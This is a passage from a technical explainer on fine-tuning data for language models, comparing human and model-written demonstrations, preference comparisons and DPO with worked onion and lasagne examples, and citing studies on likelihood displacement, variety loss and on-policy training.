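With shorter solutions, the gap is smaller. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Mistral model scored 44.3% on GSM8K when trained on the dataset's own solutions, 58.1% with Claude's and 61.7% with GPT-4's. Rewording the dataset's solutions raised the score to 49.7%, so wording accounts for perhaps a third of GPT-4's advantage. The rest may come from how fully GPT-4 explains each step. On a set of programming problems, the model scored 30.3% with the original solutions and 37.0% with GPT-4's, and rewording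 didn't help.

Training on a model's explanations can also lead to lower scores than training on answers alone. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the Mistral model scored 77.2% after training on only the correct choices, 66.2% with GPT-4's responses and 55.5% with Claude's.

In mathematics and programming, model-written responses have usually trained better models than human-written ones, and Li and colleagues' programming results are consistent with this. Human writers are easiest to do without in these subjects because developers can check answers automatically.

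### Human prompts with model responses

Ma and colleagues asked whether people were still useful for writing prompts. They took about 454,000 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and replaced the original replies with new ones written by two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models write both the prompts and the replies. To produce a Magpie prompt, a chat model receives only the text that normally precedes a user's message, then writes the message.

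The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples from each source, and GPT-4 marked the responses out of 10 on MT-Bench:

| Who wrote the responses | Examples | Score, model-written prompts | Score, human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Magpie) or 405B (human prompts) | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

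The first two rows are the most useful, because the same model wrote both sets of responses. Human prompts added 0.6 to 0.7 points. Some of this gain may come from selection, since the team chose the highest-rated examples from its larger pool. In the last row, a larger model answered the human prompts, so the small gain there could come from better responses.

On the full datasets, human prompts gave better results for three of the four base models. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which scored 6.49 with human prompts and 6.85 with Magpie's. It did better with human prompts on the first turn of a conversation but much worse on the second, probably because the strongest Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations and Ma and colleagues' set doesn't.

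Who wrote the responses made a bigger difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when the team trained it on the collection's original replies from 2023, picking the best where there were several, and 6.82 when they trained it on new replies from Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with an old set of good prompts may therefore gain more from having a newer model answer them again than from collecting new prompts.

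The study has no human-written responses, so it can't show whether people would have answered better. It does suggest that real users make requests that models don't produce when they invent a user. A model asked to make up a request tends to write a clear one, while real people send half a sentence or paste in an email without saying what they want done with it.

### What a model's text costs, and what comes with it

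The strongest argument for model-written responses is cost. Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). At that rate, if each demonstration takes an expert three hours, 10,000 would cost over $3 million before review. Ma and colleagues generated about 450,000 responses with Gemma 2 on a single graphics processor.

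Another advantage of model-written demonstrations is consistency, at least in tone and format, because a developer can give one model one set of instructions instead of training hundreds of writers. But the teacher model repeats its faults just as consistently. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students of reasoning models can learn to reason at unnecessary length. Students can also pick up a teacher's opinions, as models trained on WildChat did, and its less visible traits.

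Sameness is easiest to see when a question has many possible answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked online survey participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using a chatbot, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. The other 153 participants most often named someone they knew, such as a friend or a dead relative, and only one chose a scientist.

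On a question about drones and privacy, the suspected chatbot answers covered more themes each (a median of four, compared with one) but were more alike in meaning. A reviewer reading one of them might well prefer it to a human answer, and would notice the similarity only after reading many.

### What people can add

Experts' knowledge of things that models don't know is a weaker reason to hire them than it seems, because of the problem Schulman described with facts that are new to the model. Ma and colleagues found a related limit when they translated their English prompts into Japanese and had models answer them. Models trained on the results followed instructions in Japanese well but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. Better prompts about Japan would probably need Japanese writers, and the finished model might still need a source where it can look up the answers.

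Human judgment is a better reason to use people. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who trains models through Mercor, told CBS News that she looks at structure, characterisation and clumsy transitions. A scene can be grammatical and eventful and still not work, and no automatic check will show why. Sometimes the purpose is to learn what people would decide. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) fine-tuned models on 303 people's yes-or-no decisions in situations such as customer service and academic integrity, with and without their explanations. A teacher model could have produced thousands of decisions, but they would not have shown what people would decide.

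The experiments on mathematics and programming don't test work of this kind. Most of the evidence that experts improve it comes from the experts themselves and from companies that sell their time. A developer should therefore train a model with and without the experts' contributions before paying for a large set.

Human writers' independence from existing models is the hardest benefit to replace. If those models all make the same mistake, such as misreading a common type of medical note, a teacher model will repeat it and a judge model may approve it. A doctor who has never read a chatbot's version has a good chance of noticing the mistake, but only if the doctor writes the response or at least reads the draft sceptically.

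### What companies hire experts to do

Many experts are now paid to write much more than an answer. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, a feature by Josh Dzieza, describes how Katya, an out-of-work writer, joined a project through Mercor and wrote prompts, ideal responses and criteria for judging them. Each task took several hours.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the feature, explains why companies want the criteria. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a program either runs or fails. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies are paying professionals to write one.

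Suppose the prompt contains a lasagne recipe for four and asks for a version for ten. The ideal response is the new recipe, and a cook might add these criteria:

- Multiplies every ingredient by 2.5.
- Keeps the oven temperature the same.
- Suggests two dishes, or a longer baking time for one deep dish.
- Does not multiply the baking time by 2.5.

The ideal response shows one good answer, but a developer can use the criteria to score any number of a model's attempts and choose among them in rejection sampling. Writing the response first probably helps the cook find the criteria, because baking time only comes up when someone works through the recipe.

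Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for a similar mixture of "research questions, answers, and evaluation materials". Specialists can earn more. CBS News found a listing that offers up to $350 an hour for a psychiatry expert to design clinical scenarios and judge models' responses.

In other projects, the model has to produce a complete piece of professional work. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, told El Cronista, in *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, that her team writes tasks based on invented cases. In one, the model has to write the social and developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using a file that includes interviews with the parents and the child, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, so people supply the problem and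 the standard while the model does most of the writing.

The market for human training data is large. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $10 billion for Mercor and $25 billion for its competitor Surge AI. These figures show how much AI companies are willing to spend on human work, but not how much of that spending goes to demonstrations rather than criteria or comparisons.

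Working conditions are often poor, which can affect the data. R's advertised rate was $50 an hour, but about half his tasks were reviews at $25, and he earned nothing if the model solved his question too quickly. That rule rewards people for finding questions that are hard for the model, whether or not anyone would ask them. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. In a piece excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler says she was hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. It is hard to learn complicated guidelines in two weeks, and people have little reason to raise problems with them if the project may end within days.

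### When the human writer uses a chatbot

A company that pays for human writing may receive text written by a model. Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, though she gave no figure. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software partly to prevent this.

The measured rates of language model use come from cheaper crowd work. Xu and Malkin cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models on a text summarising task. In their own survey, from July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, of using them, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

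They mainly looked for people who had copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted to using a chatbot. None of this proves who wrote an answer, and a survey paying $1.25 is very different from a project paying $100 an hour. The figures are a reason to check expert data, but they can't be used to estimate how much of it is fake.

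Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases among 50 participants, compared with four without the request, but this difference is too small to rely on. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste. Suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but this did not ensure good answers, as 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

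For a developer, a contractor secretly using a chatbot is worse than generating the responses openly. The developer pays a person's rate for text from an unknown model, and can't choose a better model or draw several responses and keep the best. The developer also can't assume that the contractor read the text carefully. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all the chatbots the team tried got it right.

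It also makes research harder to interpret. If a chatbot wrote part of a "human" dataset, an experiment that compares the dataset with a model's responses will understate the difference between human and model responses.

A total ban on contractors using models is hard to enforce, and for many tasks it isn't worth the trouble, because a model's draft corrected by an expert may be what the developer needs. It is better to let contractors use a model where a draft is acceptable, pay them for the time they spend checking it, and store the draft with the final version, as Scale AI's format does. The developer can keep the ban for the fewer tasks where independence from a model matters, and check those responses for pasted text.

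## What does a comparison teach that a demonstration does not?

Unlike a demonstration, a judge's choice between two responses identifies one as worse than the other, but it gives the model no new text to learn from.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks why onions make people cry, and a model has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | Great question! Onions are one of our oldest crops. Cutting one releases a gas that irritates your eyes. Happy cooking! | 0.6 |
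| Good | Cutting one releases a gas that irritates your eyes, and they water to wash it out. | 0.3 |
| Fabricated | A 1987 study in Leeds found that the smell brings back sad memories. | 0.1 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each answer as a single token with one raw score, or logit. A demonstration of the good answer has a loss of −log 0.3, or 1.204. The gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Each entry is the answer's probability, with 1 subtracted for the demonstrated answer. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction from the gradient, so the good answer's logit rises and the others fall.

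The demonstration pushes the padded answer down six times as hard as the fabricated one, although inventing a study is a much worse fault than opening with a cheerful greeting. This is because a demonstration pushes other answers down according to how likely they are, regardless of how bad they are.

### From choices to scores

To learn from comparisons, developers need to connect a judge's choices with the quality of the responses. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score and makes its chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

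P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the good answer scores 2, the padded one 1 and the fabricated one −1, judges should prefer the good answer to the padded one 73% of the time and to the fabricated one 95% of the time.

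Nobody observes these scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. Its loss for one comparison is

L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l is the one the judge rejected. With the scores above, the loss for "good over fabricated" is 0.049. If the reward model had the two scores the wrong way round, it would be 3.049.

Comparisons can rank answers without showing whether any of them is good enough, because adding 10 to every score from the reward model would leave its training loss unchanged. Demonstrations can supply a fixed point for the scores. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

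Touvron and colleagues also asked Meta's contractors to rate how much better the winner was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". In the loss, they subtracted a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores, with a larger margin for clearer wins. This trained the reward model to score clearly different responses further apart.

### The DPO loss

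In RLHF, the language model then learns to write responses that maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The average is over responses the model itself writes, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y for prompt x. The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from that copy, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving.

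Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the known solution to this problem:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and the scores above, the best model gives the padded answer a probability of 0.42, the good one 0.57 and the fabricated one 0.009. A model trained on demonstrations learns to produce each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the data. With scores, a low score can make an answer rare even if the original model wrote it often. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants a model that can recognize the misconception but doesn't state it as fact half the time.

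Solving the equation for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when this expression goes into the reward-model loss. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)])

The language model can therefore learn directly from the comparisons, without writing new responses during training.

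### The same three answers under DPO

Suppose a judge prefers the good answer to the fabricated one, and DPO starts with the model equal to its reference. The loss starts at 0.693, as it does for any pair. The gradient is −β/2 for the good answer's logit, β/2 for the fabricated answer's and zero for the padded answer's. The table compares one step of size 1 on the demonstration with one on the comparison, using β = 1.

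| Answer | Starting probability | Logit change, demonstration | Probability after | Logit change, comparison | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.600 | −0.6 | 0.322 | 0 | 0.519 |
| Good | 0.300 | +0.7 | 0.590 | +0.5 | 0.428 |
| Fabricated | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.088 | −0.5 | 0.053 |

The directions of the changes matter more than their sizes, because a smaller β would shrink every change from the comparison. The comparison nearly halves the probability of the fabricated answer, while the demonstration hardly affects it. The padded answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

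This comparison contains no information about padding. To discourage padding, the developer needs another pair in which a judge prefers the good answer to the padded one. If the judge sees only the padded and fabricated answers, DPO will make the padded one more likely, because the judge preferred it.

The demonstration reduces padding without anyone having to identify it as a fault. But if the model had a fourth answer, worded differently and just as good, the demonstration would lower that answer's logit too, while the comparison would leave it unchanged.

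DPO also updates the model less on a pair it has already learned. The loss gradient for each pair is scaled by σ(−m), where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.047 when m reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could cause the model's text to degenerate.

### Is judging easier than writing?

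Many of the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations because they provide a denser training signal. Touvron and colleagues give two main reasons for changing their minds. First, even good contractors vary a lot in how well they write, and a model trained on their work learns from the worst examples as well as the best. They argue that people are more consistent when choosing between two answers. Second, they argue that SFT can't take a model beyond the ability of its most skilled writers, whereas people can judge work they couldn't have produced, just as they can appreciate a painting without being able to paint.

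The first reason follows from how SFT copies frequencies. The team's evidence is that the worst answers disappeared over successive versions of Llama 2. But the team measured this with reward-model scores, which the training was designed to raise, so the scores don't show how much better readers found the answers.

The limit on SFT is less strict than the team suggests. If each writer makes different mistakes, a model that always picks the most likely words may avoid most of them and write better than any one contractor. Rejection sampling can also produce demonstrations that no contractor could have written. But something has to choose the best sample, which supports the team's view that judgments are valuable.

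Whether judging is easier than writing also depends on the task. Most people can tell which of two limericks is funnier without being able to write either. The fabricated onion answer is harder to judge, because a careful judge has to search for a study that doesn't exist, which may take longer than writing a correct answer. A judge in a hurry may prefer it because it cites a source. Checking a long proof can also take as long as writing one.

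Close comparisons are also hard to learn from. Touvron and colleagues tested how often their two final reward models agreed with the judge's choice on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Judge's rating of the preferred response | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
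| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Human judges also agreed with each other less when responses were similar. Comparisons are therefore best for ruling out clearly worse answers, and they probably become less informative as a model improves and its answers get closer in quality.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Some wrong choices do little harm. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite research suggesting that more than 25% of the labels in the HH-RLHF preference dataset are unreliable. If a fraction ε of choices is flipped at random and the true chance of winning is P, the chance of winning in the data is

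P′ = (1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

If P is 95% and ε is 25%, P′ is 72.5%. The better answer still wins most comparisons, but the score difference implied by the data falls from 2.9 to 1.0.

Im and Li prove something similar for DPO and related methods. With enough data and clearly distinguishable preferences, the model can learn to rank new pairs almost perfectly even when many preference labels are randomly flipped. When preferences are harder to tell apart, it needs far more examples. Their theory makes the simplifying assumption that each response is a single token. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B on statements about personality and behaviour, accuracy fell at different rates on different datasets, as the theory predicts.

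More data won't correct a mistake that most judges share. If judges like padding, the reward model gives padded answers high scores, and training produces more of them. If the writers of demonstrations like padding, SFT mostly reproduces it at the rate they use it, while preference training can push it well beyond the rate in the demonstrations.

Judges sometimes reward the wrong thing, as GPT-4o did in mathematics and crowd workers did with imitations of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Judges who reward caution could cause this, but so could cautious demonstrations.

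The Llama 2 argument is therefore most convincing for qualities a reader can see in the response, such as clarity or humour. To check factual claims and long calculations, judges need time, sources and knowledge of the subject, so judging a response may not be much easier than writing one.

### What InstructGPT's result can tell us

InstructGPT provides the best-known evidence that comparisons help. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version 73.4% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. People who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the training group's choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other group's with 69.6%, so they hadn't simply learned one group's tastes.

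But this isn't a fair test of the two kinds of data, because InstructGPT had the same demonstrations plus more human work, more prompts and more training. Its comparisons also covered far more customer prompts, and the main test used customer prompts too, so some of the improvement may come from training on more prompts like those in the test. A fairer test would have spent the same amount on extra demonstrations for the customer prompts used in the comparisons.

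### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran a fairer test. They used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and made demonstrations 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget, with comparisons making up the rest. They trained mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Models trained on both kinds of data went through SFT first, then DPO.

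With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best results usually came from using a larger share of comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

When trained with DPO alone, without demonstrations, smaller models improved little or not at all. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics.

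The researchers read 50 mathematics responses to find out why. Base models often answered with only a word or a number, even when a prompt asked for steps. DPO on 10,000 comparisons encouraged some reasoning but didn't teach the right format or improve accuracy much. Spending the first tenth of the budget on demonstrations solved most of the problem, and smaller shares also helped. The team reports gains of 15–20% on tests such as GSM8K.

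This is probably because DPO discourages large departures from the reference model. If that model almost never works through a problem step by step, doing so is hard to learn through DPO. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, helped slightly. Training on a few demonstrations first changes the reference model itself, so DPO can start from a model whose answers are closer to the right kind.

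All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GPT-4o wrote some of the training data and judged two of the tasks. The exact proportions may not apply to larger models, but the pattern appeared across tasks and model sizes, which is a strong reason to start with some demonstrations.

### What each label costs

In their main experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues treated a demonstration and a comparison as costing the same. They also looked at actual prices, taking those for GPT-4o from their own mathematics data in February 2025 and those for human annotators from earlier research.

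| Who supplies the label | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.67 |

A GPT-4o comparison cost about half as much as a demonstration. The researchers estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a human comparison, but the prices they cite imply roughly 0.75 to 1.5 times, so human comparisons may not be cheaper.

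These prices are also for fairly simple work. At Mercor's average rate, a demonstration that takes an expert three hours costs $315, while a comparison of two finished answers that takes 20 minutes costs $35. If the expert has to check every calculation in both answers, the comparison could cost more than writing one good answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested other price ratios for mathematics and instruction following, with a demonstration costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. After some initial SFT, spending more on comparisons was usually better. Demonstrations were better for small budgets, or when they cost much less than comparisons.

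### Do preferences carry over to other subjects?

A developer may have comparisons for one kind of prompt but need the model to answer another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. In one experiment, they trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5 nano compared each summary with a human-written one. These are the results for Llama when it trained only on Reddit material:

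| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm like PPO, but it scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. All three methods did about equally well on news, but DPO did much better than GRPO on Reddit. DPO's win rate therefore fell by 31.8 points between Reddit and news, while GRPO's fell by only 3.8. The researchers conclude from this that methods such as DPO adapt too closely to their training subject, but the larger drop isn't a reason to avoid DPO for news.

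The comparisons taught something that carried over to news, since all three methods beat SFT there by more than 20 points. But SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries reached 57.3% on news without any comparisons, almost as high as the three methods.

In another experiment, the models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. Llama's win rate on cooking was 60.1% after SFT and only slightly higher, 61.5%, after DPO. The judge gave credit to answers that treated cooking like an engineering problem. When the researchers told it to penalise these answers, the win rates fell to 57.1% after SFT and 57.6% after DPO. A developer who wants cooking answers that sound like a cook's should therefore tell judges to look for this, and include some demonstrations by cooks.

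### Why preference training reduces variety

The formula for the best model under RLHF shows how a slight preference can almost eliminate an acceptable answer. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and judges prefer the first 62% of the time. This implies a score difference of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best model's odds in favour of the first story are

exp(0.5 / 0.1) = 148

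It therefore writes the first story 99.3% of the time. If the same two stories appeared in demonstrations in a ratio of 62 to 38, SFT would teach the model to write them in that ratio. In practice, training usually stops before a model reaches either optimum, but preference training pushes much harder towards a single answer.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how training on comparisons affects variety by having Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. They compared the summaries' embeddings to score how much their meanings differed, with higher scores for more variety. SFT already tends to reduce variety, and the comparisons reduced it further. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries, 0.24 with DPO, and 0.32 with ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a comparison between two responses.

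Variety also depended on who wrote the preferred responses. The team made another set of pairs by treating a larger model's summary as better than the original one. Training on these pairs with DPO and similar methods lowered the variety score to between 0.07 and 0.08. About 10% of the trained models' summaries began "The article discusses" and moved on to what the author argued or recommended, as did 10.5% of the larger model's own summaries but only 0.2% of human-written ones. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the same data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25.

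The models trained on these pairs also had some of the highest win rates on news. Each summary was fluent and clear, and the judge read them one at a time, which couldn't reveal that they were all alike. Comparing two responses to the same prompt wouldn't have revealed this either.

Losing variety does little harm when a prompt asks for facts. Touvron and colleagues found that preference training made Llama 2 answer factual prompts nearly the same way each time, while its responses to creative prompts, such as "Write a poem", stayed varied. This is roughly what a user would want, but the test covered only 20 prompts and measured overlap in wording, not ideas.

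### The good answer that nobody sampled

A comparison can only include responses that someone has collected. Suppose the model writes an excellent onion answer only once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer draws two responses for each comparison, that answer will appear in about 0.2% of pairs, so a set of 100 pairs will usually not include it.

In the theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO receives no signal about a response that never appears in the data, so it doesn't update the model's probability for that response. In real models, training on other pairs can still change that probability indirectly, because what a model learns from one response affects others, but nothing in the data identifies the missing response as good.

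A demonstration addresses this directly, because its loss would be 6.9 and the gradient on the answer's logit would be −0.999, close to the largest possible magnitude. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where they say that SFT can make useful behaviour available to a model, while preference training on a fixed dataset mostly changes how often the model does each of the things it can already do.

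A person can also write the missing answer and pair it with one of the model's weaker responses. The written answer is itself a demonstration, and the developer still has to pay someone to write it.

### How the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO rewards a model for preferring one answer to another, but not for making the preferred answer likely. Starting from the original onion probabilities, consider two possible results of training on "good over fabricated":

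| Result | Padded | Good | Fabricated | DPO loss, β = 1 | SFT loss on the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| First | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.182 | 0.981 |
| Second | 0.840 | 0.150 | 0.010 | 0.182 | 1.897 |

In both results, the good answer is 15 times as likely as the fabricated one, so the DPO loss is the same. But in the second, the good answer is half as likely as it was at the start, and the padded answer has gained the probability it lost. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the preferred response becomes less likely while the loss improves.

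The gradient helps explain where the probability goes. Lowering the fabricated answer's probability alone would change the logits of the padded, good and fabricated answers in proportion to (+0.6, +0.3, −0.9), so the padded answer, already the likeliest, would gain most. Raising the good answer's probability changes them in proportion to (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1). The two changes sum to zero for the padded answer, so its logit stays the same.

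In this example, the good answer can only become more likely, because each answer has its own logit. In a real model, thousands of responses share the same parameters, so the two effects may not cancel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which strongly pushing down an already unlikely response can concentrate probability on whatever was most likely before. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies close similarity between the preferred and rejected responses as another important reason the preferred response can become less likely. If two answers are almost identical, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the probability of the other.

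*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO reduced the log probability of preferred responses by 11.90 in a small model, Pythia-410M, and of rejected responses by 26.35. The preferred responses became nearly 150,000 times less likely, which for a 100-token response would be an average drop of about 11% in each token's probability. Their advantage over the rejected responses still grew. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same effect in programming tasks, while SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred response.

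*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) points out that displacement isn't always harmful. Users won't notice if the lost probability goes to other good explanations of onions, but if it goes to padded or false answers, the model gets worse even as its training loss improves. A developer should therefore track the probability of preferred responses during DPO and read samples to see what the model now writes instead.

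Combining the DPO loss with the SFT loss on the preferred response can help, because the SFT term would favour the first result in the table over the second. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding the SFT term prevented this.

DPO can also undo good behaviour learned from demonstrations. Karouzos and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a larger model's safe responses, and 95.6% of its responses to prompts about violence were then safe. After DPO on pairs that preferred those same responses, the figure fell to 63.1%. Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation. The drop didn't occur with Llama, so developers need to test each model.

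### Why most developers use both

Demonstrations usually come first because comparisons teach little when all of the model's responses are poor. If a base model responds to a question with another question, a judge can pick the better of two such responses, but neither shows much about how to answer. After SFT, the model's responses are close enough to good answers for the judge's choices to provide a useful training signal.

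SFT also provides the reference model that DPO needs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the response pairs. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone, in effect treating those responses as demonstrations.

Demonstrations should resemble the comparisons that follow. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on news summaries, then used DPO on Reddit comparisons. The resulting model won 67.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 56.8% on news. Adding SFT on Reddit summaries between the two stages raised its win rate to 91.9% on Reddit and 65.6% on news, though some of the gain may come from the extra training.

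Comparisons are useful for correcting faults that remain in the model's own answers after training on demonstrations. Suppose the model sometimes invents a study. A writer who doesn't know this may produce another good explanation of onions, but that demonstration hardly reduces the fault. A judge comparing the model's answers can see the invented study and reject the answer that contains it.

Before paying for data on a new kind of prompt, a developer can sample perhaps ten responses from the model. If none is good, someone needs to write a demonstration. If some are good and others bad, comparisons are probably a better use of the money, provided the judges can tell the good responses from the bad ones.

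## Does it matter whether the training text is the model's own?

In SFT, a model usually trains on demonstrations it didn't write, while in reinforcement learning it trains on responses it has just written. So when reinforcement learning does better than SFT, it is hard to say why. The model may learn more from a reward than from a reference response, or it may learn better from its own text.

| Training method | Who wrote the text? | Does the model also learn from bad responses? |
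|---|---|---|
| SFT on written demonstrations | Someone else | No |
| DPO on a fixed file of comparisons | Often another model | Yes |
| SFT on the best of the model's own responses | The model | No |
| Reinforcement learning | The model | Yes |

Most studies compare the first row with the last, which changes both columns at once.

### How small mistakes add up

The usual theoretical argument for on-policy text concerns compounding errors. Take a card game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. For 10, 10, 4 and 4, a demonstration might be:

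> 10 × 10 = 100. 100 − 4 = 96. 96 ÷ 4 = 24.

A model trained on such solutions may start with 10 + 10 = 20 and 20 + 4 = 24, which reaches 24 but leaves a 4 unused. No correct demonstration contains this position, so the data doesn't show what to do next. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, which showed that a system that learns only from an expert's actions drifts into situations the expert never met and then makes more and more errors.

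Suppose a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and, once wrong, stays wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε

If ε is 1%, a model that never recovers from a mistake averages about 37 wrong steps in 100, or 114 in 200. A model that always recovers on the next step averages about one in 100, or two in 200. Doubling the length roughly triples the number of wrong steps for the first model and only doubles it for the second.

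Real models fall somewhere in between. Pretraining text includes people correcting themselves, and demonstrations of long reasoning often include a false start and its correction. But these examples show how to recover from the writer's mistakes, which may not be the ones the model makes.

### The case for a model's own text

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* to test whether models learn rules or memorise answers. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, models followed directions through city streets, given as compass points in training and as "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some initial SFT, then compared more SFT with reinforcement learning.

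| Task under the new rule | Start | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

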